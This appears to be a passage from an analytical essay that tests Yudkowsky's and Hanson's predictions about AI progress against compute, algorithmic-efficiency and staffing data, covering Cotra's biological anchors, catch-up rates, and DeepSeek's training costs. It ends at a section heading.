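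In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. She used several comparisons with living things, which she called biological anchors. One was the total computation that animal brains had performed over the history of evolution. Others were based on estimates of how many examples a neural network (a program loosely modelled on the brain, which learns from examples) would need to see if it were about as large as the human brain. Cotra weighted the anchors, projected how quickly AI developers would gain access to more computing power and better methods, and estimated when they would be able to train such an AI. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay about the ensuing dispute, she put the chance of this at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

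Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. He argued that the arrival date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot on a graph. He thought the brain reveals almost nothing about the third, because it is a single example built by evolution's own peculiar methods. He compared the argument to an absurd prediction that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, about as much power as the brain uses.

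Yudkowsky also thought that such estimates were bound to be too high, because knowledge accumulates and researchers will find methods that need less computing power than the one a forecaster has in mind. In a conversation from late 2021, he and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed a version of the brain-sized network that would take 10<sup>13</sup> training steps of 10<sup>16</sup> operations each, or 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in total. Yudkowsky expected that anyone who learned how the first human-level AI really worked would drop the comparison with biology. Ngo was not convinced that more knowledge would always support Yudkowsky's view. Learning the details of how humans came to outstrip chimpanzees had made him less inclined to expect a sudden takeoff in AI.

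The comparison with watts is a fair warning against false precision, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's own guess that a desktop computer would be enough. If the brain is no guide to what AI needs, the slowness of its neurons is poor evidence for that guess.

Cotra's forecast now looks too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that she was broadly right about how AI would progress. Companies built giant data centres, and their models improved fairly predictably as the computation grew. Her main error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when Epoch AI's figures suggest that they became three times as efficient each year. Yudkowsky had stressed that a new paradigm would make her calculation irrelevant, but the retrospective judges that none had appeared by 2026. He had also argued that AI would come sooner than she predicted, either because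 existing methods succeeded quickly, which seems to be happening, or because researchers found better ones.

### What the leading models have used

The 2012 program was AlexNet, which learned to recognise objects in photographs. Its creators trained it in under a week on two gaming graphics cards that together cost about $1,000. Graphics cards suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that checks the two men's predictions against later events, points out that the main elements of AlexNet's design already existed. AlexNet succeeded largely because the cards let its creators train a much bigger network than they otherwise could have.

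The table compares AlexNet with three later models. The figure for GPT-3, a large language model, comes from OpenAI, and the others are Epoch AI's estimates. The last column is calculated for a computer that runs nonstop at full speed and has unlimited memory.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one 2008 desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 4 months |
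| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 190,000 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 13 million years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 320 million years |

AlexNet changed the course of the field in 2012, and a patient hobbyist could have trained it on an ordinary desktop computer. At that time, a forecaster who expected the important advances to need little hardware still had a reasonable case. Eight years later, the leading language model needed 600,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, and no private individual of ordinary means could have paid for it.

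Training compute grew about fivefold a year between AlexNet and Grok 4. From GPT-4 to Grok 4 it grew a little more slowly, at about fourfold a year, and the retrospective on Cotra's forecast cites an Epoch AI figure of 3.6-fold. Spending rose too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and Epoch AI estimated about $500 million for Grok 4. These sums are for single models, and a pioneer also has to pay for the experiments that lead up to them.

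There are no published estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies knows whether training runs have kept growing at the same pace. AI data centres have grown, however. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly 47 million times the 20 watts a human brain uses.

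Hanson had come closer to predicting this. After the 2011 debate he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to vast knowledge and computing resources. In 2008 Yudkowsky had said that a stupid algorithm gains only a little from each large increase in computing power. Language models have behaved roughly this way, since each further gain has required several times as much computation as the one before. But Yudkowsky underestimated how far companies could get by paying for one increase after another. He conceded to Ngo that GPT-3 was some evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had expected.

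### Training on a desktop, and running on one

A 1996 desktop would need about 160 billion years to train Grok 4, more than ten times the age of the universe. A good 2008 graphics card, which could do about 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second, would need 16 million years. To finish in three months on 2008 desktops, a developer would need about 1.3 billion of them working together without any losses. The market research firm Gartner estimated that just over a billion personal computers were in use worldwide that year. Yudkowsky's 1999 hope of borrowing the planet's spare computing power was coincidentally about the right scale for a 2025 model.

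Running a finished model is much cheaper. A language model writes one word-piece at a time, and each takes about two operations for every parameter (an adjustable number set during training) that the model uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters at each step. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, a word-piece takes about 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP:

- A 2008 desktop could do the arithmetic in two seconds, so an answer of 300 word-pieces would take ten minutes.
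- A 1996 desktop would need about 17 minutes per word-piece, and three and a half days for the same answer.

Memory makes this harder. Even if each parameter is stored in half a byte, the active ones take up about 25 gigabytes, and a 2008 desktop typically had two to four gigabytes of memory. It would have to read the rest from its hard disk, at perhaps 100 megabytes a second, which adds about four minutes to every word-piece. The 300-word-piece answer would then take most of a day. Current models often write thousands of word-pieces of reasoning before they answer a hard question, and ten thousand would take the desktop about a month.

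This still counts in Yudkowsky's favour. A 2008 desktop could run, very slowly, a language model far beyond anything that existed in 2008. It would be much too slow to hold a conversation, but it falls short by a factor of hundreds or thousands for running the model, compared with more than a billion for training it. His claim was about running a mind, and it has held up much better than the idea that a small group could produce one with the same equipment.

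When training a model takes much more computing power than running it, a small group might be able to use somebody else's powerful model long before it could train its own. This is very different from the basement forecast, in which the small group is the first to have the AI.

### Could much less have been enough?

The growth in training compute refutes the prediction that leading AI would be built with little computing power, but it leaves open whether it could be. Nobody has shown that a model as good as Grok 4 requires as much as 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year.

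The brain is some evidence that present AI methods are wasteful. By the calculation above, thirty years of human learning take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. GPT-4's training used about 20 times as much, yet GPT-4 could not do everything an adult can. *Thoughts on hardware* describes a related puzzle, which is that the brain uses about ten million times less computation for learning, relative to what it needs for running, than one would expect by extrapolating from language models.

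But counting only FLOP may understate how much computing the brain does to learn. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that moving data in and out of memory matters too. Graphics chips can do arithmetic hundreds of times faster than they can fetch the numbers to work on, while the brain stores and processes information in the same place. The article estimates that a human brain moves far more data while learning than GPT-4 did in training. It concludes that the brain is not an especially wasteful design, and that human-level AI will need roughly as much training compute as GPT-4 used.

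Yudkowsky argues that researchers have relied on huge amounts of computation because they don't know how to do better. In a later exchange with Ngo, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson*, he attributed this to "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". He added that such limitations can last, so if AI arrives soon, it might well be through using huge amounts of computation.

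A reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson* supported Yudkowsky with a thought experiment meant to suggest that ideas were scarcer than hardware. If someone had sent modern graphics chips back to 2008 without any modern research, researchers might still have needed many years to invent today's language models. If someone had sent only the research, the reader thought that people could have had a small language model working within a year by linking together the hardware they already had.

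The reader's example was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, which took about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train. Roadrunner, the fastest computer in the world in 2008, could have done that in roughly six months at full speed. A single desktop would have needed more than 9,000 years. Even with perfect knowledge of the methods of 2021, a small team in 2008 would have needed a national laboratory's supercomputer to train a model that is weak by current standards. To do much better on a desktop, the team would have needed a method that nobody has found yet.

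*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that, whatever Yudkowsky thinks now, anyone who believed him in 2008 would have been extremely surprised by how much computation AI used in the following decade. His explanation is also hard to test. However much computation the leading developers use, a believer can say that cleverer people would have used less, and it is hard to see what could refute this unless the claim includes a date or describes the method. The claim that someone will find a method that needs little computation before the methods that need a lot succeed is easier to test. If it were right, groups with little hardware should occasionally produce the best system in the world at some broad task. According to the essay, even AI start-ups that try to be frugal buy machines that would have been the fastest supercomputer on Earth in 2008. That exaggerates somewhat, because AI chips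 reach their highest speeds only with low-precision arithmetic, but these machines are still far more powerful than a desktop.

The record is only weak evidence against Byrnes's forecast, in *Foom & Doom 1*, of a different kind of AI that takes "frighteningly little training compute". It is much stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's forecasts in 2001 and 2008 that a modest machine would be enough for the people who actually built the first powerful AI.

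## Do better algorithms help small teams or large ones?

Leading companies have increased their training compute about fourfold each year, but the cost of matching any given older model keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Training a program to 93% accuracy on it cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, which would explain only a fourfold drop over those four years. Better algorithms presumably explain most of the rest.

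If algorithms keep improving, a small team will one day be able to train a model as good as the best of 2026. But large companies can use better algorithms too, and run them on far more computers.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

If an old method needs 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to reach some test score and a new one needs 10<sup>21</sup>, the new method is ten times as efficient. For a lab, adopting it is equivalent to keeping the old method and buying ten times as many chips.

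According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), programmers in 2019 could match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, with 44 times less compute, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the measured gain depends heavily on which level of performance the researcher picks as the target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so progress looks modest, but they might need an astronomical amount to reach a hard one, which makes better algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress.

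For language models, the best-known estimate is a threefold gain each year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that algorithmic progress makes each parameter and each word of text count for more at a steady exponential rate, and looked for the rate that best fitted the data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. Their confidence interval of 5 to 14 months means the compute needed fell by a factor of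 between 1.8 and 5.3 each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a sixfold gain. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k·ln(F) + b

Better algorithms raise b. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, within each of three Llama generations. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year. But the estimated factor is 4 using Llama 2 alone and 20 using Llama 3.1 alone. With statistical error included, it ranges from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

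*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), gives a still higher estimate using a simpler method. Its author chose a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and identified the models that had each set a new record for reaching that score with the least compute. The slope of a line through those models gives the rate of progress at that score. Across a range of scores, the median gain was 16 times a year and the weighted average was about 60 times.

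### Why the estimates differ

The threefold and sixtyfold figures measure different things. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI measured how quickly anyone can match a capability level that somebody has already reached, including through later training for particular skills.

Catching up is easier than going first because followers know that the goal is possible and may know how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities while using 3% of the compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

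MIRI's method also scores reasoning models at their highest level of effort, so developers can reach a given score with less training compute by using more inference compute. A few models can have a large effect on the results too. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* describes a case in which Grok 3 was the first to reach a certain score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, though algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. The estimated rates of progress for individual scores ranged from about 2 times a year to 30,000 times a year.

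One critic argued that a couple of inefficient models caused the high average. The author removed them and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44. The critic withdrew the claim and agreed that 3 was too low for catching up, but still thought MIRI's figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

At the other end, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured a gain of only 1.57 times a year. They trained small models using published methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that researchers were crediting algorithms with gains that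 came from better data.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8–5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across many benchmarks, excluding distilled models | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with an existing level, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60, depending on the average used; overall guess 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI | Overall guess, including later training | 10 | 2–50 |
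| Patel and Han, 2026 | Small pretraining experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

Estimates that agree may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of a 3- to 4-fold improvement a year, but one of them is for the cost of running a model, not training it.

If data explains much of the progress, small teams benefit in one respect, because anyone can download the improved collections of text. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for bad text. But companies can't rely on free text for everything, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments where models learn to carry out tasks.

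### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe how rising efficiency affects developers with different budgets. A developer spends i dollars on compute, and hardware prices determine how much that buys, b = f<sub>h</sub>(i). The algorithm turns this compute into performance, p = f<sub>a</sub>(b). Performance is therefore p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i)), so better chips or better algorithms raise the performance a given budget buys.

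Better algorithms have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can get better performance from the same budget.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, all with constant budgets. At first none of them can train a model with a particular capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor can do so first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has a much better model.

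The estimates above can show how long this might take. Suppose a team has a hundredth of the leader's compute, and the compute needed to match the leader's present model falls by a factor of r each year. The team can match that model after t years, where r<sup>t</sup> = 100, so t = ln(100)/ln(r). The last column assumes that the leader's compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the team's stays the same.

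| Efficiency gain per year | Years until the team matches the leader's present model | Leader's compute advantage by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 33,000 times |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 3,500 times |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 1,000 times |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 480 times |

If the team's compute also grew fourfold a year, the leader would still have 100 times as much. The wait would then be 1.9 years with a threefold efficiency gain and ten months with a sixtyfold one.

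Faster catch-up greatly shortens the team's wait, but it doesn't put the team ahead of the leader. The two highest rates in the table come from followers who can learn from better models. A team that caught up with the leader would have no better models to learn from, so its progress would probably slow.

A hundredth of the leader's compute is also a lot for a small group. For Grok 4, it would have cost about $5 million. A team with $50,000 would have one ten-thousandth of the leader's compute. It would need 8.4 years to match the leader's present model if algorithmic efficiency rose threefold each year, 5.1 years if it rose sixfold and 2.2 years if it rose sixtyfold.

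Pilz and colleagues argue that leading AI developers have further advantages in practice. These developers can afford to raise their spending much faster than others, and they hire many of the researchers who find new algorithms. They also publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019, but published almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023.

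A small team could keep an algorithm secret too, as the basement forecast assumes. If the team had a hundredth of the leader's compute but an algorithm 1,000 times as efficient, it could do as much as a team with ten times the leader's compute and the ordinary algorithm. The forecast therefore depends on one team finding an improvement larger than its disadvantage in compute and being the only one that has it, rather than on algorithms improving quickly across the whole field.

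### Could everyone end up equal?

A leader loses its advantage in performance when there is nothing left to improve, because the access effect lets everyone else catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. For example, programs have been able to recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company would gain almost nothing by spending a hundred times more on the problem.

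In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that the returns to extra compute will shrink. As a result, they expect developers with small budgets to eventually build models nearly as good as the best, even if the richest companies increase their compute exponentially faster than everyone else.

The formula for loss shows how this is possible. Training can only reduce the part of the loss above E. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of that part, and that a small developer has 1.00 left to remove. A leader with 100 times as much compute has 0.64 left. If algorithms then become 10,000 times as efficient for both, the small developer has 0.41 left and the leader has 0.26, so the lead shrinks from 0.36 to 0.15. Even with infinite compute, the leader could then be ahead by at most 0.41, because the small developer has only that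 much left to remove.

The argument depends on whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in what a model can do. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson give reasons to think that loss captures important capabilities. But many small improvements in prediction might add up to the difference between a model that can finish a month-long project and one that can't. A small lead can also be worth a lot in direct competition. Pilz and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where a slightly faster trader can take most of the profit.

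The answer also depends on how capability is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) observes that scores on a benchmark must converge, because no model can score more than 100%. The length of task a model can complete is more informative because it has no upper limit. Even on that measure, using more inference compute on a single task brings sharply diminishing returns, which makes it harder for a rich developer to stay ahead this way. But the developer can also run many more copies of its model on different tasks, and that advantage remains when everyone's models are equally good.

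Convergence would also help thousands of other small groups, so it would not give any one of them a lead.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The calculations so far assume that a better algorithm helps every developer by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that the most important improvements have helped large developers much more than small ones.

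A 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, researchers took small language models and removed improvements one at a time, such as newer ways of adjusting parameters during training. Most made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual combined effect was 7.9-fold. Even after including improvements they had not tested, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain at this scale.

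They then compared two language model designs, the LSTM and the Transformer, at several sizes. Most language models before 2017 used the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. The Transformer, which replaced it, can look back at all the earlier words directly. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

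This happens when the new method's error falls more steeply as compute grows. Suppose that error falls in proportion to C<sup>−0.08</sup> with the old method and C<sup>−0.10</sup> with the new one. Leaving constants aside, the old method needs C<sup>1.25</sup> to match what the new one does with C, so the new method's advantage is C<sup>0.25</sup>. A developer with 10,000 times more compute gets ten times more benefit from the same idea. (These exponents are invented to make the arithmetic easy.)

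Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured trends to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimated that the Transformer alone gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text gave another 3.7-fold gain. Smaller improvements brought the total to about 3,360-fold. Both of the first two gains grow with scale, and together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

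At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, by contrast, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient over the whole period. A 2008 desktop could finish a training run of that size in just over two days. So at the scale of a home computer, algorithms improved less than hardware, which would have become about 32 times better in ten years under Moore's law (the tendency of chips to double in power every two years).

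The size of known algorithmic gains at small scale is a serious problem for the idea that one secret insight could make up for a lack of hardware. The Transformer is the largest known improvement in the period, but in small experiments its gain was equivalent to having 8 to 29 times as much compute. A team with a hundredth of the leader's compute would have needed an improvement several times larger to match the leader. A company with more compute would also have gained more from the same idea if it had learned of it.

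The evidence is limited. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and the estimates for 2023 depend on trends continuing far beyond the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. They didn't run experiments on data, and they left out newer methods for training models to reason. Epoch AI finds it persuasive that gains from better algorithms depend on scale, but warns against relying too much on one study. It notes that capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute barely grew, and says better data seems a more likely explanation for that.

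*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, and compares two simple models of it. In the usual model, capability is A·T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, so doubling A always doubles capability. In the other, capability is min(A, T)·T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A is already larger than T, a better algorithm does not increase capability until there is more compute.

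The same work suggests another explanation, that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scale because their companies kept buying more compute. If hardware had stopped growing, they might have found more ideas that work well on small machines. The past record can't rule this out. But a small team hoping to find such ideas would be working on a problem that the rest of the field has had little reason to solve.

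### How much compute does it take to find an idea?

A small team might still make an important discovery even if others gain more from it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to estimate how much compute past discoveries had needed. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each one, he added up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it.

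The results are encouraging for small teams. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, usually because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible with eight or fewer H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Eight H100s cost very roughly a quarter of a million dollars, which a start-up or a wealthy enthusiast could afford.

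The Transformer experiments would have taken a 2008 desktop 25 years, so they still needed far more computing power than Yudkowsky had in mind. Some innovations also need many chips even though they involve little computation. Testing ZeRO, a method for dividing a model among many machines, required hardware capable of 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, about 600 times as fast as the Transformer team's machine.

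The requirements are rising, too. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the total computation used grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

Barnett's totals leave out unpublished failed experiments, the earlier research each discovery built on, and most of the later work to check that an idea still helps in a large model. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly, and a team with fewer might have made the same discoveries with smaller experiments.

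Checking whether an idea works at large scale could be the hardest part for a small team. An idea that looks unremarkable on a small machine might be very valuable on a large one, and the team would have no way to tell. The reverse also happens. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

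The Transformer took much less computing power to discover than to benefit from fully. Eight chips were enough to show that it worked, but most of its estimated 352-fold gain appeared only in training runs hundreds of times larger than all the original experiments combined.

### The DeepSeek test

DeepSeek is the best-known recent case of a developer building a strong model with relatively little compute. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a language model competitive with some of the best American models. Its technical report put the cost of training at $5.576 million. A month later the company released R1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed only four months earlier. DeepSeek later said in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000.

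DeepSeek calculated the V3 figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The technical report says this covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the hardware. At OpenAI, as noted earlier, final training runs used about a tenth of research and development compute. If the same was true at DeepSeek, the compute for the whole project would have cost about $56 million.

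The final run used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. It would have taken 318 years on a single H800. At perhaps $30,000 each, the chips would have cost about $60 million to buy. DeepSeek also had access to a cluster of about 10,000 older Nvidia chips that its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already built. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 newer ones as well, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that number.

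V3's efficiency gains were real but consistent with the general trend. The model activates 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier, and implies that the compute required fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The true rate was higher because V3 was a better model than GPT-4, but a sudden breakthrough isn't needed to explain it. Epoch AI makes a similar point about R1, and adds that distillation may have helped.

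DeepSeek also drew heavily on other people's ideas. It had itself developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for V3. Even that count may overstate DeepSeek's share, because companies are more likely to cite their own work.

DeepSeek's example therefore shows that a well-equipped company can come close to the leaders within months, using much less compute than they had. This makes a lead harder to keep. But DeepSeek's example doesn't show that a few people with ordinary computers could do the same, or that a follower's methods would let it overtake the leader.

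DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, gives some idea of when a very small team might catch up. It took an estimated 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, only slightly more than V3. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, MIRI predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would match its score on the Artificial Analysis index with about 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so current scores can't be used to check the prediction. If it was right, and the chips were as productive as DeepSeek's, the training run would cost about $320,000. A small team could afford that, provided it already knew what to do, but its model would be only as good as one that DeepSeek had released a year earlier.

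## How many people and ideas has progress taken?

A small team can cheaply copy a year-old model only because somebody else has already worked out how to build it. That work takes people and ideas as well as chips, and Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how many people and ideas it needs.

### Ten insights or thousands

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten major insights about intelligence were still missing, each the size of the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had explained how to reason about cause and effect. He based this on comparing what an encyclopedia of cognitive science covered with what it left unexplained. He said the number was "definitely not one", not a thousand, and "probably not a hundred either".

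Yudkowsky's main argument for a low number of insights, which he discussed with Hanson, was the size of the human genome. It holds about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90% of that to be junk. The rest has to specify the whole body as well as the brain, so he doubted that the brain's design could involve a thousand deep mathematical insights. He admitted that this was more intuition than measurement. But 75 megabytes is enough for a thousand documents of about 12,000 words each, so the genome's small size alone doesn't rule out a thousand insights.

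Later in the debate, Hanson said that a box in a basement could overtake the world only if there were many powerful architectural insights left for it to find. Yudkowsky answered that it might need just one or two. This is consistent with his earlier guess of ten, which counted the ideas the whole field lacked. Other researchers could publish the first eight or nine, and the last one or two would put a single team ahead. Yudkowsky told the audience that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its own most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would release theirs.

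The small-team forecast depends heavily on other people finding the earlier insights. Suppose ten insights are needed, and a team has a 5% chance of being the first to find any given one. Its chance of being the first to find the final insight is also 5%, but its chance of being the first to find all ten is about one in ten trillion.

Hanson based his estimate of thousands of insights on the usual pattern of innovation, in which a few good ideas are followed by a great deal of detail. He had spent nine years as an AI researcher, and he recalled that older colleagues often recognised a supposedly new design as an old one under another name. In 2008 he suggested that insights follow something like a power law, with a few large ones and many small ones.

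Small insights matter because their effects multiply. A hundred independent improvements of 3% each compound to a 19-fold gain. A team with a secret idea worth a factor of ten would still trail a rival that had made all hundred, unless it could make enough of them too.

Progress since 2011 gives both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. Two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text, account for most of the gain in training efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. This seems to fit Yudkowsky's view that progress comes from a few big ideas. But the work inside the companies looks more like the many small improvements Hanson expected. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which sides with Hanson on how AI progress happens, cites an interview in which Altman described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3 rather than a few large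 ones.

There is no agreed way to count insights, so nobody can settle the exact number. The transformer, for example, could count as one idea or as a combination of several older ones. A generous reader could list fewer than ten major ideas behind current language models and conclude that Yudkowsky guessed well. However, he expected insights into how intelligence works, and researchers found several of these methods largely by trial and error, without a theory that explains why they succeed.

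### Architecture and content

Hanson based his argument that knowledge matters more than design partly on Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules. Eurisko improved itself for a while, then slowed down and stopped. Lenat thought it had too little knowledge, so he went on to create Cyc. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had far more knowledge and still hadn't taken off. Hanson said nobody knew how much knowledge would be enough.

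Hanson imagined giving a group of people better brains and leaving them alone in a forest. He expected the rest of humanity to outcompete them, because it would have all the knowledge built up over thousands of years. Yudkowsky returned to his comparison with chimpanzees, which know some things that people don't, such as how to fish for ants with a stick, but aren't ahead of people in any branch of science.

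In 2017 Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, as new evidence for his view. In about three days it learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, so it didn't need the skill people had accumulated over centuries. Hanson considered this very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see everything their opponents do, began by learning from human games.

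Language models rely far more on human content. Companies train them on a large fraction of everything people have written, and without it the models would contain very little knowledge. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson* sided with Hanson on this point for that reason, though the essay itself left it undecided. Yudkowsky was partly right about architecture. A single fairly simple design now works for text, images and speech, whereas Hanson had expected minds to need many specialised parts.

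AI systems also acquired their knowledge in a way closer to what Yudkowsky pictured than to Cyc's method. In the 2011 debate, he imagined an AI that "just sucked all that content that it was interested in off the Internet". Nobody had to enter the world's knowledge by hand, but learning it took far more computing power than a small team's desktops could supply.

### What author lists show

The number of people credited on important AI papers has risen about a thousandfold since 2012.

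| Work | Year | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 |
| The transformer | 2017 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | More than 250 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | More than 3,000 |

These lists don't all count the same thing. The first two papers introduced methods, while the others describe large products. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 include people who worked on legal questions, finance and communications. The lists also don't show how long each person worked. If three people work full-time on one project for a year and 3,000 people each spend a tenth of a year on another, the second project has a thousand times as many people but only a hundred times as much work. Companies also differ in how generously they give credit.

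In other ways the lists are too short. AlexNet had three authors, but it was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that nearly 50,000 people around the world had helped to label through an online marketplace. The lists also omit the engineers who design and make the chips, and the people who wrote the billions of web pages used to train language models.

A long list of contributors shows how many people a company used, which may be more than it needed, so the division of work is more informative. Google's 2023 report on PaLM 2, a language model that came before Gemini, credited 18 people for data, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson*. It credited fewer for the model's architecture and more for infrastructure. If architecture had been the main difficulty, more of the staff would probably have worked on it.

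### From an idea to a leading model

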